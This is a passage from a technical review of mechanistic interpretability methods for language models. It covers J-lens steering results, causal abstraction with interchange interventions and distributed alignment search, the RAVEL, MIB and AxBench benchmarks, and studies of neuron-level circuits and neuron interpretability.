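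The logit-lens direction did almost as well, restoring the true name in 12 answers compared with 13 for the J-lens direction, according to an automatic check that looked only for that name. This may not contradict the results from Claude. The intervention covered layers from roughly 61 to 94 per cent of the way through Minerva, and in the corresponding layers of Sonnet 4.5 the two lenses' vectors already point in similar directions. The J-lens has more room for an advantage in earlier layers.

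A further check suggests how the corrections came about. On 116 prompts that Minerva answered correctly, removing the true name's vector made the name disappear from 99 answers, while removing a random direction did so in 3. The sentences otherwise stayed intact. For example, one answer attributed the *Mona Lisa* to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The intervention therefore stops the model from writing a particular name. In the 25 false-premise prompts, the removed name was the false one, which also appeared in the question, so removing its vector at every position may have stopped the model from reading it too. Either effect could lead the model to give the true name even if the false name's coordinate is not a step in how the model recalls the fact. The sample is also narrow, since 18 of the 25 prompts used the same type of framing.

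### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

The review's author, whom Anthropic identifies as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also repeated several of the interventions in the Qwen replication. Nanda's group measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. For comparison, they swapped the final answer, the Chinese word for the intermediate, and the logit-lens vectors.

The swaps that provide the strongest evidence in Claude have not yet worked in Qwen. As with the readouts, the multilingual and typo results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not. Swaps on verbal reports had a weak effect in the expected direction. Two-step questions at first seemed to show a weak effect, but the group then found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used pairs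 such as France and Paris, whose directions are linearly related. The Frenchness explanation, which seems unlikely for Claude, may therefore be correct for some of Qwen's answers.

The group had more success with the directions for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", which appear in Qwen's readouts of ambiguous text. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers steered against these directions during its reply, it gave a sincere account of the nutritional benefits of eggs. Steering against these directions reduced recognition of puns, rhymes and wordplay more than steering against the comparison directions did. But the researchers used only two prompts of each kind, steering at a single position had no effect, and ablating the directions had little effect.

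Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for readouts. If a J-lens vector only partly matches the direction the model uses, removing it leaves some of the concept behind. A stronger intervention can compensate, but it also amplifies the error in the vector. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for running swaps on open models, includes a warning that smaller models are easy to oversteer and need swaps at fewer layers. A swap may therefore fail because the vector was inaccurate or the strength was wrong, even if the model does use the concept.

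## Testing coordinates against a stated causal model

An *interchange intervention* replaces a coordinate's value with the value it takes on another input, whereas a coordinate swap can introduce values that the model never produces on its own. Researchers compare the model's answer after the intervention with the prediction of an algorithm they wrote down beforehand. If the two agree under every such intervention, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the model, a simpler description that stays correct when someone interferes with the computation.

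### From an algorithm to a prediction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Drawn as a graph, the algorithm has arrows from a and b to S, and from S and c to the output. An *alignment* matches each variable to a part of the network, for instance S to one coordinate of a middle layer. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a *base* input, (1, 2, 4). It outputs 7.
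2. Run it on a *source* input, (5, 3, 1), and record the coordinate. In the algorithm, S is 8 for this input.
3. Run the base input again, but give the coordinate its recorded value.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With S = 8 and c = 4, the output should be 12.

The correct answers to the two inputs are 7 and 9, so a network that outputs 12 has combined the source's S with the base's c. Other hypotheses about the coordinate predict other outputs:

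| what the coordinate holds | value on the source | output after patching |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8 | 12 |
| a | 5 | 11 |
| b + c | 4 | 5 |
| a + b + c | 9 | 9 |
| nothing the network uses | – | 7 |

The test can distinguish two coordinates only if the inputs make them give different outputs. If the source were (5, 3, 4), a coordinate for a + b and a coordinate for the final total would both give 12.

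*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the patched network and the patched algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network output after patching = algorithm output after patching]

Here N is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 60 per cent is poor if the only outputs are "true" and "false", but well above chance if there are a hundred possible answers.

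### A rotation that hides the variables

The result depends on the basis as well as on the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

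and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

Suppose h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. The base (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying h₁ from the source into the base run should then make the network respond as if its input were (1, 1) and output "true". But the hidden values now sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false".

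The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂, and every interchange intervention on them gives the predicted answer. A failed test in one basis is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the variable.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues' solution, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), is to train the rotation. The researcher picks a variable, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, then proceeds as follows:

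1. Collect base–source pairs and run the algorithm on each, with the variable patched, to get the expected answer y*.
2. Start with k random perpendicular unit directions, written as the rows of a matrix R. These are the first k axes of a rotated basis.
3. Run the model on both inputs and replace the base's part of this subspace with the source's: h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b).
4. Run the remaining layers and compute the loss, −log p(y*), which is low when the patched model gives the expected answer.
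5. Backpropagate the loss through those layers and adjust R, keeping its rows perpendicular. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA, preferably on new ones.

The gradient in step 5 has a simple form when k = 1. Write r for the single direction, Δ for h_s − h_b, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the patched activation. Before the correction that keeps r at unit length, the gradient with respect to r is

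(r·Δ)g + (r·g)Δ

The update combines a direction that the output is sensitive to with a direction along which the two activations differ. LIB and ACE combine the same two kinds of information, but they average over inputs without using a hypothesis. DAS instead takes its derivative at the patched activation, for the answer that the algorithm predicts.

In the earlier example, y = 0.1·h₁ + 2·h₂, the only one-dimensional subspace that transfers y exactly from source to base is the gradient direction, (0.05, 1.00). The ACE direction, (0.98, 0.20), does not transfer y exactly, because patching uses the same direction to measure the difference between source and base and to write that difference into the base.

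The original method fixes the size k in advance, so finding the right k means training several versions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns k as well. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the patched value mixes source and base in that proportion. Training moves the boundary between coordinates taken from the source and those left unchanged.

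A simpler alternative keeps an existing basis and trains only a *mask*, which selects the coordinates to patch. This makes it possible to test PCA or an SAE with the same supervision as DAS. The methods differ greatly in how much a researcher has to tell them:

| method | what the researcher supplies |
|---|---|
| PCA, SAE | activations |
| LIB | activations and Jacobians to the next layer |
| Jacobian lens | general text and Jacobians to the end of the network |
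| ACE | prompts for one task and the outputs to differentiate |
| learned mask | a basis, and input pairs with the answers expected after patching |
| DAS | input pairs with the answers expected after patching |

The first three can find a direction that nobody was looking for, whereas DAS searches only for variables in the algorithm it has been given. DAS also trains on the quantity that IIA measures, so a high IIA score is less surprising from DAS than from a basis computed without the expected answers.

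### Perfect scores on two tasks

Geiger and colleagues first trained a small network on *hierarchical equality*. Given two pairs of objects, it had to output true if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither, and false if they matched within only one. The right answer is true for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but false for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm computes whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results.

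In the first of three hidden layers, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent for this algorithm. The best alignment with groups of individual neurons, found by brute-force search, reached 60 per cent, and chance is about 50. The 100 per cent result used eight dimensions for each of the two equalities, which together took up the whole 16-neuron layer. DAS also reached 97 per cent with only two dimensions for each equality, which is more impressive. These figures come from the data used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs.

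The second task used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" versus "car", and some contained a negation. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS again found a perfect alignment, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable.

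They then tried to split each variable into smaller parts. In the equality network, they looked inside the subspace for the first pair's equality for a smaller subspace holding the first object's identity, but none scored above 51 per cent. The network seems to store whether the objects match without storing what they are in the same subspace. In BERT, the subspace for the relation between the two words split almost perfectly (up to 98 per cent) into one part for each word. The apparent variable for "taxi implies car" was therefore a record of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. So even a perfect IIA doesn't show whether the model computes the variable at that point or only stores the information needed to compute it.

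As a check on the search itself, DAS was applied to untrained networks, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA in small untrained networks, but it could in those whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. The broader objection that a flexible enough alignment can fit any algorithm is strongest for non-linear maps.

### Isolating one attribute: RAVEL

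Intervening on a subspace may change other answers as well as the intended one. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures both effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For cities, these include country, continent, language and time zone.

For example, copying the values in a "continent" subspace from a prompt about Tokyo to a prompt about Paris should make the model continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". The model should still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French". *Cause* is the success rate on the first kind of prompt, and *Iso* is the success rate on the second, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the mean of the two.

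Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, patching the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They kept the best layer for each method and tested on held-out entities or prompt templates.

| method | new entities | new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| mask on the standard axes | 52.2 | 49.8 |
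| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause of 0 and, on prompts the model already answers correctly, an Iso of 100. Its score would be 50, so several of these methods did little or no better than leaving the model unchanged. Differences between methods that score near 50 are weak evidence that one is better than another.

Huang and colleagues also put PCA and the SAE at a disadvantage by selecting coordinates for them with a classifier trained to predict the attribute, whereas the mask and DAS were trained on the results of interventions. A coordinate that is good for decoding "continent" may not be the one the model uses, so the table compares ways of selecting coordinates as well as bases. The SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so part of the change after patching can come from reconstruction error.

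Ordinary DAS is trained only on Cause. Patching its "continent" subspace also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Multi-task DAS adds a penalty for changing the other attributes, and it separated continent from time zone much better. It still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and these pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods. This suggests that the entanglement comes from the model and not just from the search. It may be reasonable for a model to link a city's country to its language, and a perfect score would then be impossible.

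How specific a coordinate is to its variable also depends on the layer. For the "country" subspace of multi-task DAS, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, although Cause was already fairly high at layer 8. A coordinate can thus have the expected effect several layers before it becomes specific to its variable.

### The same variables in several bases: MIB

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides the fairest comparison of bases so far. It selects coordinates the same way for the standard axes, principal components and SAE features, using masks trained on intervention results. The comparison also includes DAS and a patch of the whole vector.

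Each task in the benchmark comes with an algorithm. In the one for multiple-choice questions, the model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its label. Suppose the base question has options labelled Q, M, T and R, with the second correct, and the source question has B, H, K and W, with the fourth correct. Patching the position from the source into the base should produce R, the base question's fourth label, while patching the answer itself should produce W. For addition, the variable is the carry. The base sum, 17 + 25, carries a one and the source sum, 30 + 47, doesn't, so patching the carry from the source into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

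Mueller and colleagues left out examples that the model answered wrongly without patching. The table shows IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| | position, colour questions (Gemma-2 2B) | position, science questions (Gemma-2 2B) | carried one (Llama-3.1 8B) | a city's continent (Gemma-2 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
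| mask on standard axes | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 64 (81) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| whole vector | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

DAS scored highest in all four columns. Neither PCA nor the SAEs improved on the standard axes overall, and the SAEs were clearly worse on the multiple-choice tasks. PCA's average on the colour questions may be low because there were only about 100 training examples. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because other groups had trained them on general text, while the researchers fitted the other methods to the task.

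Mueller and colleagues call the standard axes "neurons", but on these tasks they are coordinates of the residual stream, and the architecture gives them no special role. It would therefore be surprising if their good results were due to the axes themselves. A mask can select many coordinates at once, and a large enough group may contain most of a variable's subspace in almost any basis. Training a mask on randomly rotated axes would show how much the standard axes themselves contribute, but the benchmark doesn't include this baseline.

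Not every variable in MIB distinguishes the methods. For the answer label in the colour questions, patching the whole vector in the best layer of Gemma-2 scored 100 per cent, slightly more than DAS. Late in the network, the vector at the last token has to determine the answer, so copying the whole vector copies the answer. The position variable is a harder test because the patched model has to combine the position with the labels in the base question.

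The carried one is the hardest variable to locate. Gemma-2, which splits numbers into single digits, stayed at chance, and Llama's 65 per cent is only weak evidence of success. The models may have no such variable, or they may store it in a way that no linear subspace captures. Either way, DAS did not produce a spuriously good alignment for an algorithm that seemed natural, which makes its high scores elsewhere slightly more credible.

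### Cheaper searches and weaker supervision

Later research mostly aims to outperform DAS or reduce its requirements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition based on MIB. The one team to enter the causal-variable track made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. A non-linear map can find variables that a rotation misses, but its success is weaker evidence because the map can do more of the computation itself.

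*From Directions to Regions* (2026) shows that building a competitive basis does not always require supervision. Its method, MFA, fits the local geometry of the activations without labels, and a learned mask then selects components as in MIB. It did better than DAS on the continent task, and in Llama-3.1 8B it came within two points of DAS on the other tasks. The mask still uses the expected answers, so only the basis is unsupervised. Even so, the result suggests that the poor scores of PCA and SAEs do not reflect a general limit of unsupervised methods.

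Training time is another reason to consider alternatives to DAS, which has to be trained separately for each candidate location. *PLOT* (2026) first narrows down the location without gradients, using optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions, and then runs DAS only there. On MIB's colour questions with Gemma-2 2B, this combination scored 0.875 in 25 minutes, about a twentieth of the time full DAS took, though full DAS was still the most accurate. A mask on principal components came close to the combination, at 0.857, while a mask on SAE features scored 0.756.

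Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, question whether DAS needs an algorithm, since IIA uses only the algorithm's output after patching, not the steps that produced it. They instead ask the researcher for a list of possible answers to each prompt and a rule for how the answer should change. For multiple-choice questions, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take over the source's position, so the researcher doesn't have to specify which option is correct.

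A *reading* is the model's probabilities for the listed labels, rescaled to sum to 1. If the model gives the second label a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.05, the total is 0.85, so the reading is about 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. Training adjusts a subspace until patching its value from the source run into the base run gives the base the source's reading. The inputs can be paired at random, and questions the model gets wrong are as usable as the others.

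On MIB, this method did about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it predicted the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. This matters because a causal claim should describe what the model computes, including its mistakes. The method is less demanding than DAS but still requires hypotheses. For two-digit addition, the researcher has to work out the sum both with and without the carry to write the list.

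If IIA depends only on outputs, it also can't distinguish two algorithms that predict the same output for every intervention in the test. Testing more variables and more varied inputs leaves fewer algorithms that fit the results, as in the a + b + c example.

### Detecting and steering concepts: AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares methods on a wider range of concepts but against a looser standard, with no stated algorithm. Each method is tested on 500 concepts, both for detecting text that contains the concept and for making the model write about it while still following an unrelated instruction. The second task tests whether a direction affects the output as expected, but not whether the direction acts as a variable in a computation.

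The concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE features for Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The supervised methods trained on 144 synthetic examples per concept. Another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 separately for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

| method | detection (AUC) | steering (0–2) |
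|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature reselected with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| first principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. Selecting SAE features by how well they classified the examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. These are unusually clear examples of directions that can be decoded but don't control the output well.

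PCA scored low, but Wu and colleagues used only the first component, which is the direction of greatest variance, whereas Srivastav searched 150 components for one that controlled the language of the output. The low score shows that the first component is usually a poor choice for a given concept, but it provides little evidence about the other components.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) argue that SAEs scored too low on AxBench because it relied on poor automatic descriptions of their features. They relabelled features of Gemma-2 9B with users' tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, steering then came close to LoRA's published score (LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning), but it still trailed prompting.

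Their pipeline also filtered out features with little direct effect on the output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. In their experiments, features that matched a label well tended to steer towards it, which seems to conflict with the results for the reselected features in AxBench. This is probably because Jørgensen and Hansen could discard concepts without a good match, while AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list. The new concepts may also have been easier, since prompting did better on them too.

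### The missing Jacobian entries

LIB, ACE and the Jacobian lens do not appear in any of these comparisons, including those from 2026. AxBench has two gradient-based entries, integrated gradients and input times gradient, and both scored below chance at detection (0.426 and 0.246). These results have no bearing on Jacobian-based bases, because both methods take gradients of a classifier trained on the activations, not of the model's later layers, and Wu and colleagues did not use them for steering.

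Two earlier experiments come close to such a test. Schiffman exchanged ACE cores between prompts, which is an interchange intervention, but tested the prediction of a fitted linear map rather than that of a stated algorithm. The J-lens swaps in arithmetic tested predicted answers but were not interchange interventions.

These methods would be fairly easy to enter in the benchmarks. LIB gives an ordinary basis, so a mask could select from its coordinates as MIB does with principal components. ACE could use its core for the task directly, although a core that contains everything relevant to the answer might not separate an option's position from its label.

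A researcher could test the J-lens on RAVEL without training on input pairs. The J-lens vectors for "Europe", "Asia" and the other continents span a subspace, and the researcher could copy an activation's component in that subspace from Tokyo to Paris. If the lens has found the model's variable for a city's continent, the model's answer about the continent should change and its answer about the language should not. The swaps of "France" for "China" did not test whether the lens can isolate one attribute, because they were supposed to change the capital, language and continent together. MIB would be harder, since the carried one in an addition problem has no obvious token. On either benchmark, comparing the score with that of a subspace built from logit-lens vectors for the same words would show how much the Jacobian contributed.

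## Evidence from weights and circuits, and the case for neurons

In a benchmark such as MIB, a researcher names a variable and looks for the coordinates that hold it. In *circuit tracing*, the researcher starts from a behaviour and looks for the smallest set of components that produces it. If a basis matches the parts a model computes with, that set should be small. The weights provide another check on a basis, because they determine which directions a layer amplifies, copies or ignores.

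### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The best-known argument against neurons was based on a single neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire describes two attempts from 2023 to rate their interpretability. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

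*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two more reasons for the shift to learned dictionaries. Representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

The 2023 ratings concern what makes a neuron fire, not how many neurons a model needs for a particular behaviour. Early comparisons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had found that a behaviour took more neurons than SAE features.

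### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", including harder ones with a second noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Their output measure is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. For each of four sentence templates, they built a circuit as follows:

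1. Estimate how much each component contributes to the logit difference, using 300 pairs of prompts.
2. Keep the k components with the highest scores.
3. Set all the others to their average values and run the model on 40 new pairs.
4. Do the reverse, setting the chosen components to their averages and leaving the others alone.

*Faithfulness* is the share of the logit difference that remains after step 3, and *completeness* is the share that remains after step 4. Suppose the difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every component is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. A lower completeness score is better, despite the name. The two measures are essentially the sufficiency and necessity tests that Schiffman applied to ACE.

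#### Before or after the down-projection

Earlier circuit studies had used the output of the MLP layer as their "neurons", but the matrix W₂, often called the down-projection, has already mixed the neurons together in that output. A single active neuron adds a multiple of one vector to the stream. That vector usually has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates, so describing one neuron's contribution can take thousands of output coordinates.

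Arora and colleagues instead measured the activations before the down-projection, where the elementwise nonlinearity makes the neurons a privileged basis. Circuits of similar quality were then about 100 times smaller, nearly as small as those made of SAE features. The coordinates that MIB calls neurons are also axes of the residual stream, so their scores provide little evidence about neurons measured before the down-projection.

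#### A cheaper attribution rule

The remaining gap came from the method used to estimate each component's contribution. Most circuit studies use integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path between two inputs. Here that method took ten backward passes per prompt, and its estimates can still be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with *RelP*, which needs only one backward pass.

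RelP computes gradients through a simplified copy of the model that agrees with the original on a given prompt. In the copy, the attention weights, the normalisation divisor, and the factor by which the activation function scales its input are fixed at their values for that prompt. RelP also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two activations.

For the function xy at x = 3, y = 1, multiplying each input by its derivative and adding the results gives 6, twice the function's value. Halving the total corrects this in one step, whereas the integrated gradients method requires averaging over several points to get the same answer.

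With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAEs. RelP also improved circuits made from MLP outputs and slightly improved those from SAEs trained on these outputs, but not those from SAEs trained on the residual stream. The advantage of neurons over MLP outputs also held without paired prompts. Unlike neurons, SAEs leave a reconstruction error, which Arora and colleagues allowed into SAE circuits as an extra component with no interpretation.

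Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons, so 200 is a very small share. But the test is fairly easy. It measures only the choice between two forms of a verb, and the other neurons still contribute their average activations. The attention heads also still run, so they can carry the subject's number to the position where the model uses it.

The connections between neurons are harder to summarise. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, estimated each neuron's direct effect on later ones, and deleted the weakest connections. RelP did better than integrated gradients, preserving over 80 per cent of the logit difference with about 100,000 connections. Bushnaq and colleagues had considered 59,000 connections between two layers too many for LIB's graph to be useful. The neurons behind this behaviour therefore make a short list, but there is not yet a readable diagram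 of how they interact.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used a trained dictionary to trace the same question in a different model, and had found groups of features for each step. In Llama, RelP picked out 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues then selected 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

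Some neurons fit their group's label only loosely. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as promoting words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each one by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer roughly as expected. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Adjusting just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of a set of 50 similar questions.

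This is good evidence that a few neurons affect specific steps of the calculation. It doesn't quite show that the "Texas" group is a variable, because we would expect suppressing it only to change the answer to some other capital. A stronger test would replace these activations with those from a question about Los Angeles and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". The researchers also chose the neurons for their readable descriptions and picked a steering strength for each group, so the other 234 neurons may affect the calculation in ways that are harder to describe.

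### Splitting a neuron into channels

If some neurons do combine several concepts, it may be possible to separate those concepts using the weights alone. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes a method for doing this, called ROTATE.

The dot product of a neuron's output vector with each token's unembedding row gives that token a score. If the neuron promotes one narrow concept, a few tokens should have very high scores and the rest should be close to zero, so the kurtosis of the scores should be high. Among neurons that an earlier study had linked to a single concept, the median neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

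ROTATE therefore looks for vectors v that are similar to w but have a higher kurtosis. It minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where U is the unembedding matrix and λ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding one such vector, called a *vocabulary channel*, the method hides the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and searches again, 50 times in all.

The method gets its name from writing v as a rotation of w. In practice it uses a single reflection, which can turn w into any vector of the same length, so the only constraint on v is its length. Unlike DAS, the method doesn't use its rotation to define a new basis for the whole layer.

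Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They had a language model describe each channel, write texts that matched the description and others that did not, and checked whether the neuron responded more strongly to the matching texts. Between 46 and 71 per cent of channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent for SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline.

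They also removed channels from the weights, replacing w with w − (w·v)v. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on inputs that matched the removed channel and stayed about the same on other inputs. For the output weights, the researchers had the model put the weight vector into words before and after removing a channel. Removal cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87 to 90 per cent, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it by 14 to 24 per cent on average, with wide variation.

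The input test is partly circular. It assigns each text to the channel that has the largest dot product with the activation, so removing that channel should have a large effect. Neither test measures the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so the results are better evidence that the channels are parts of a neuron's weights than that they are steps in a computation.

Channels were also useful for describing whole neurons. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a neuron had fired. On moderately strong activations, descriptions built from channels beat those from an established pipeline in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. On the strongest activations, they nearly tied with another baseline. A description based only on the texts that most activate a neuron may miss what it does at lower levels, which matters for any claim about how many functions a neuron has.

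### Are neurons already clean?

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that most neurons have a single main job. In the gated MLPs of modern models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them *poles*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

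The essay attributes most apparent mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might conclude that the neuron combined unrelated patterns.

Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1 and attributed its tangled last layer to design problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape shared by cats and cars.

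The 90 per cent figure depends on judgement. Counting weaker activations adds related subjects to each neuron, and someone has to decide whether, for example, the same idiom in two languages is one role or two. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the number only as a rough guide. The audit also doesn't establish whether these neurons matter causally, because a neuron with one clear meaning may have little effect on the output.

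#### Ablating and simulating neurons

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct tests in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide an MLP layer into many smaller networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

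They then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in, tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the activating passages were compared with random text, which makes the test easy for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado.

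A simulation gives stronger evidence. The researchers used the descriptions to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and inserting these predictions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. A description that passes this test must capture something the later layers use. The result applies to strong activations, and even there the descriptions leave something out, since 27 per cent of the recoverable damage remained.

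#### What happens in larger models

The sparsity result comes from one model. The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group writing as inneratom-ai, extended the measurement to 23 open models. For each model, the group measured how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

| model family | sizes (parameters) | neurons needed per token | increase |
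|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total grew 36-fold. For someone trying to follow a single prediction, the number matters more than the share, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to inspect. This is consistent with Arora's circuit of 200 neurons, because preserving a preference between "is" and "are" requires much less information than preserving every aspect of the next-token prediction.

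According to the reply, the original figure also favoured neurons because Tigges and colleagues had left the *shared expert*, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under their rule from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, although ranking all the neurons together brings it down to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective.

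#### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their effects instead of by the inputs that activate them. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still make the same contribution each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

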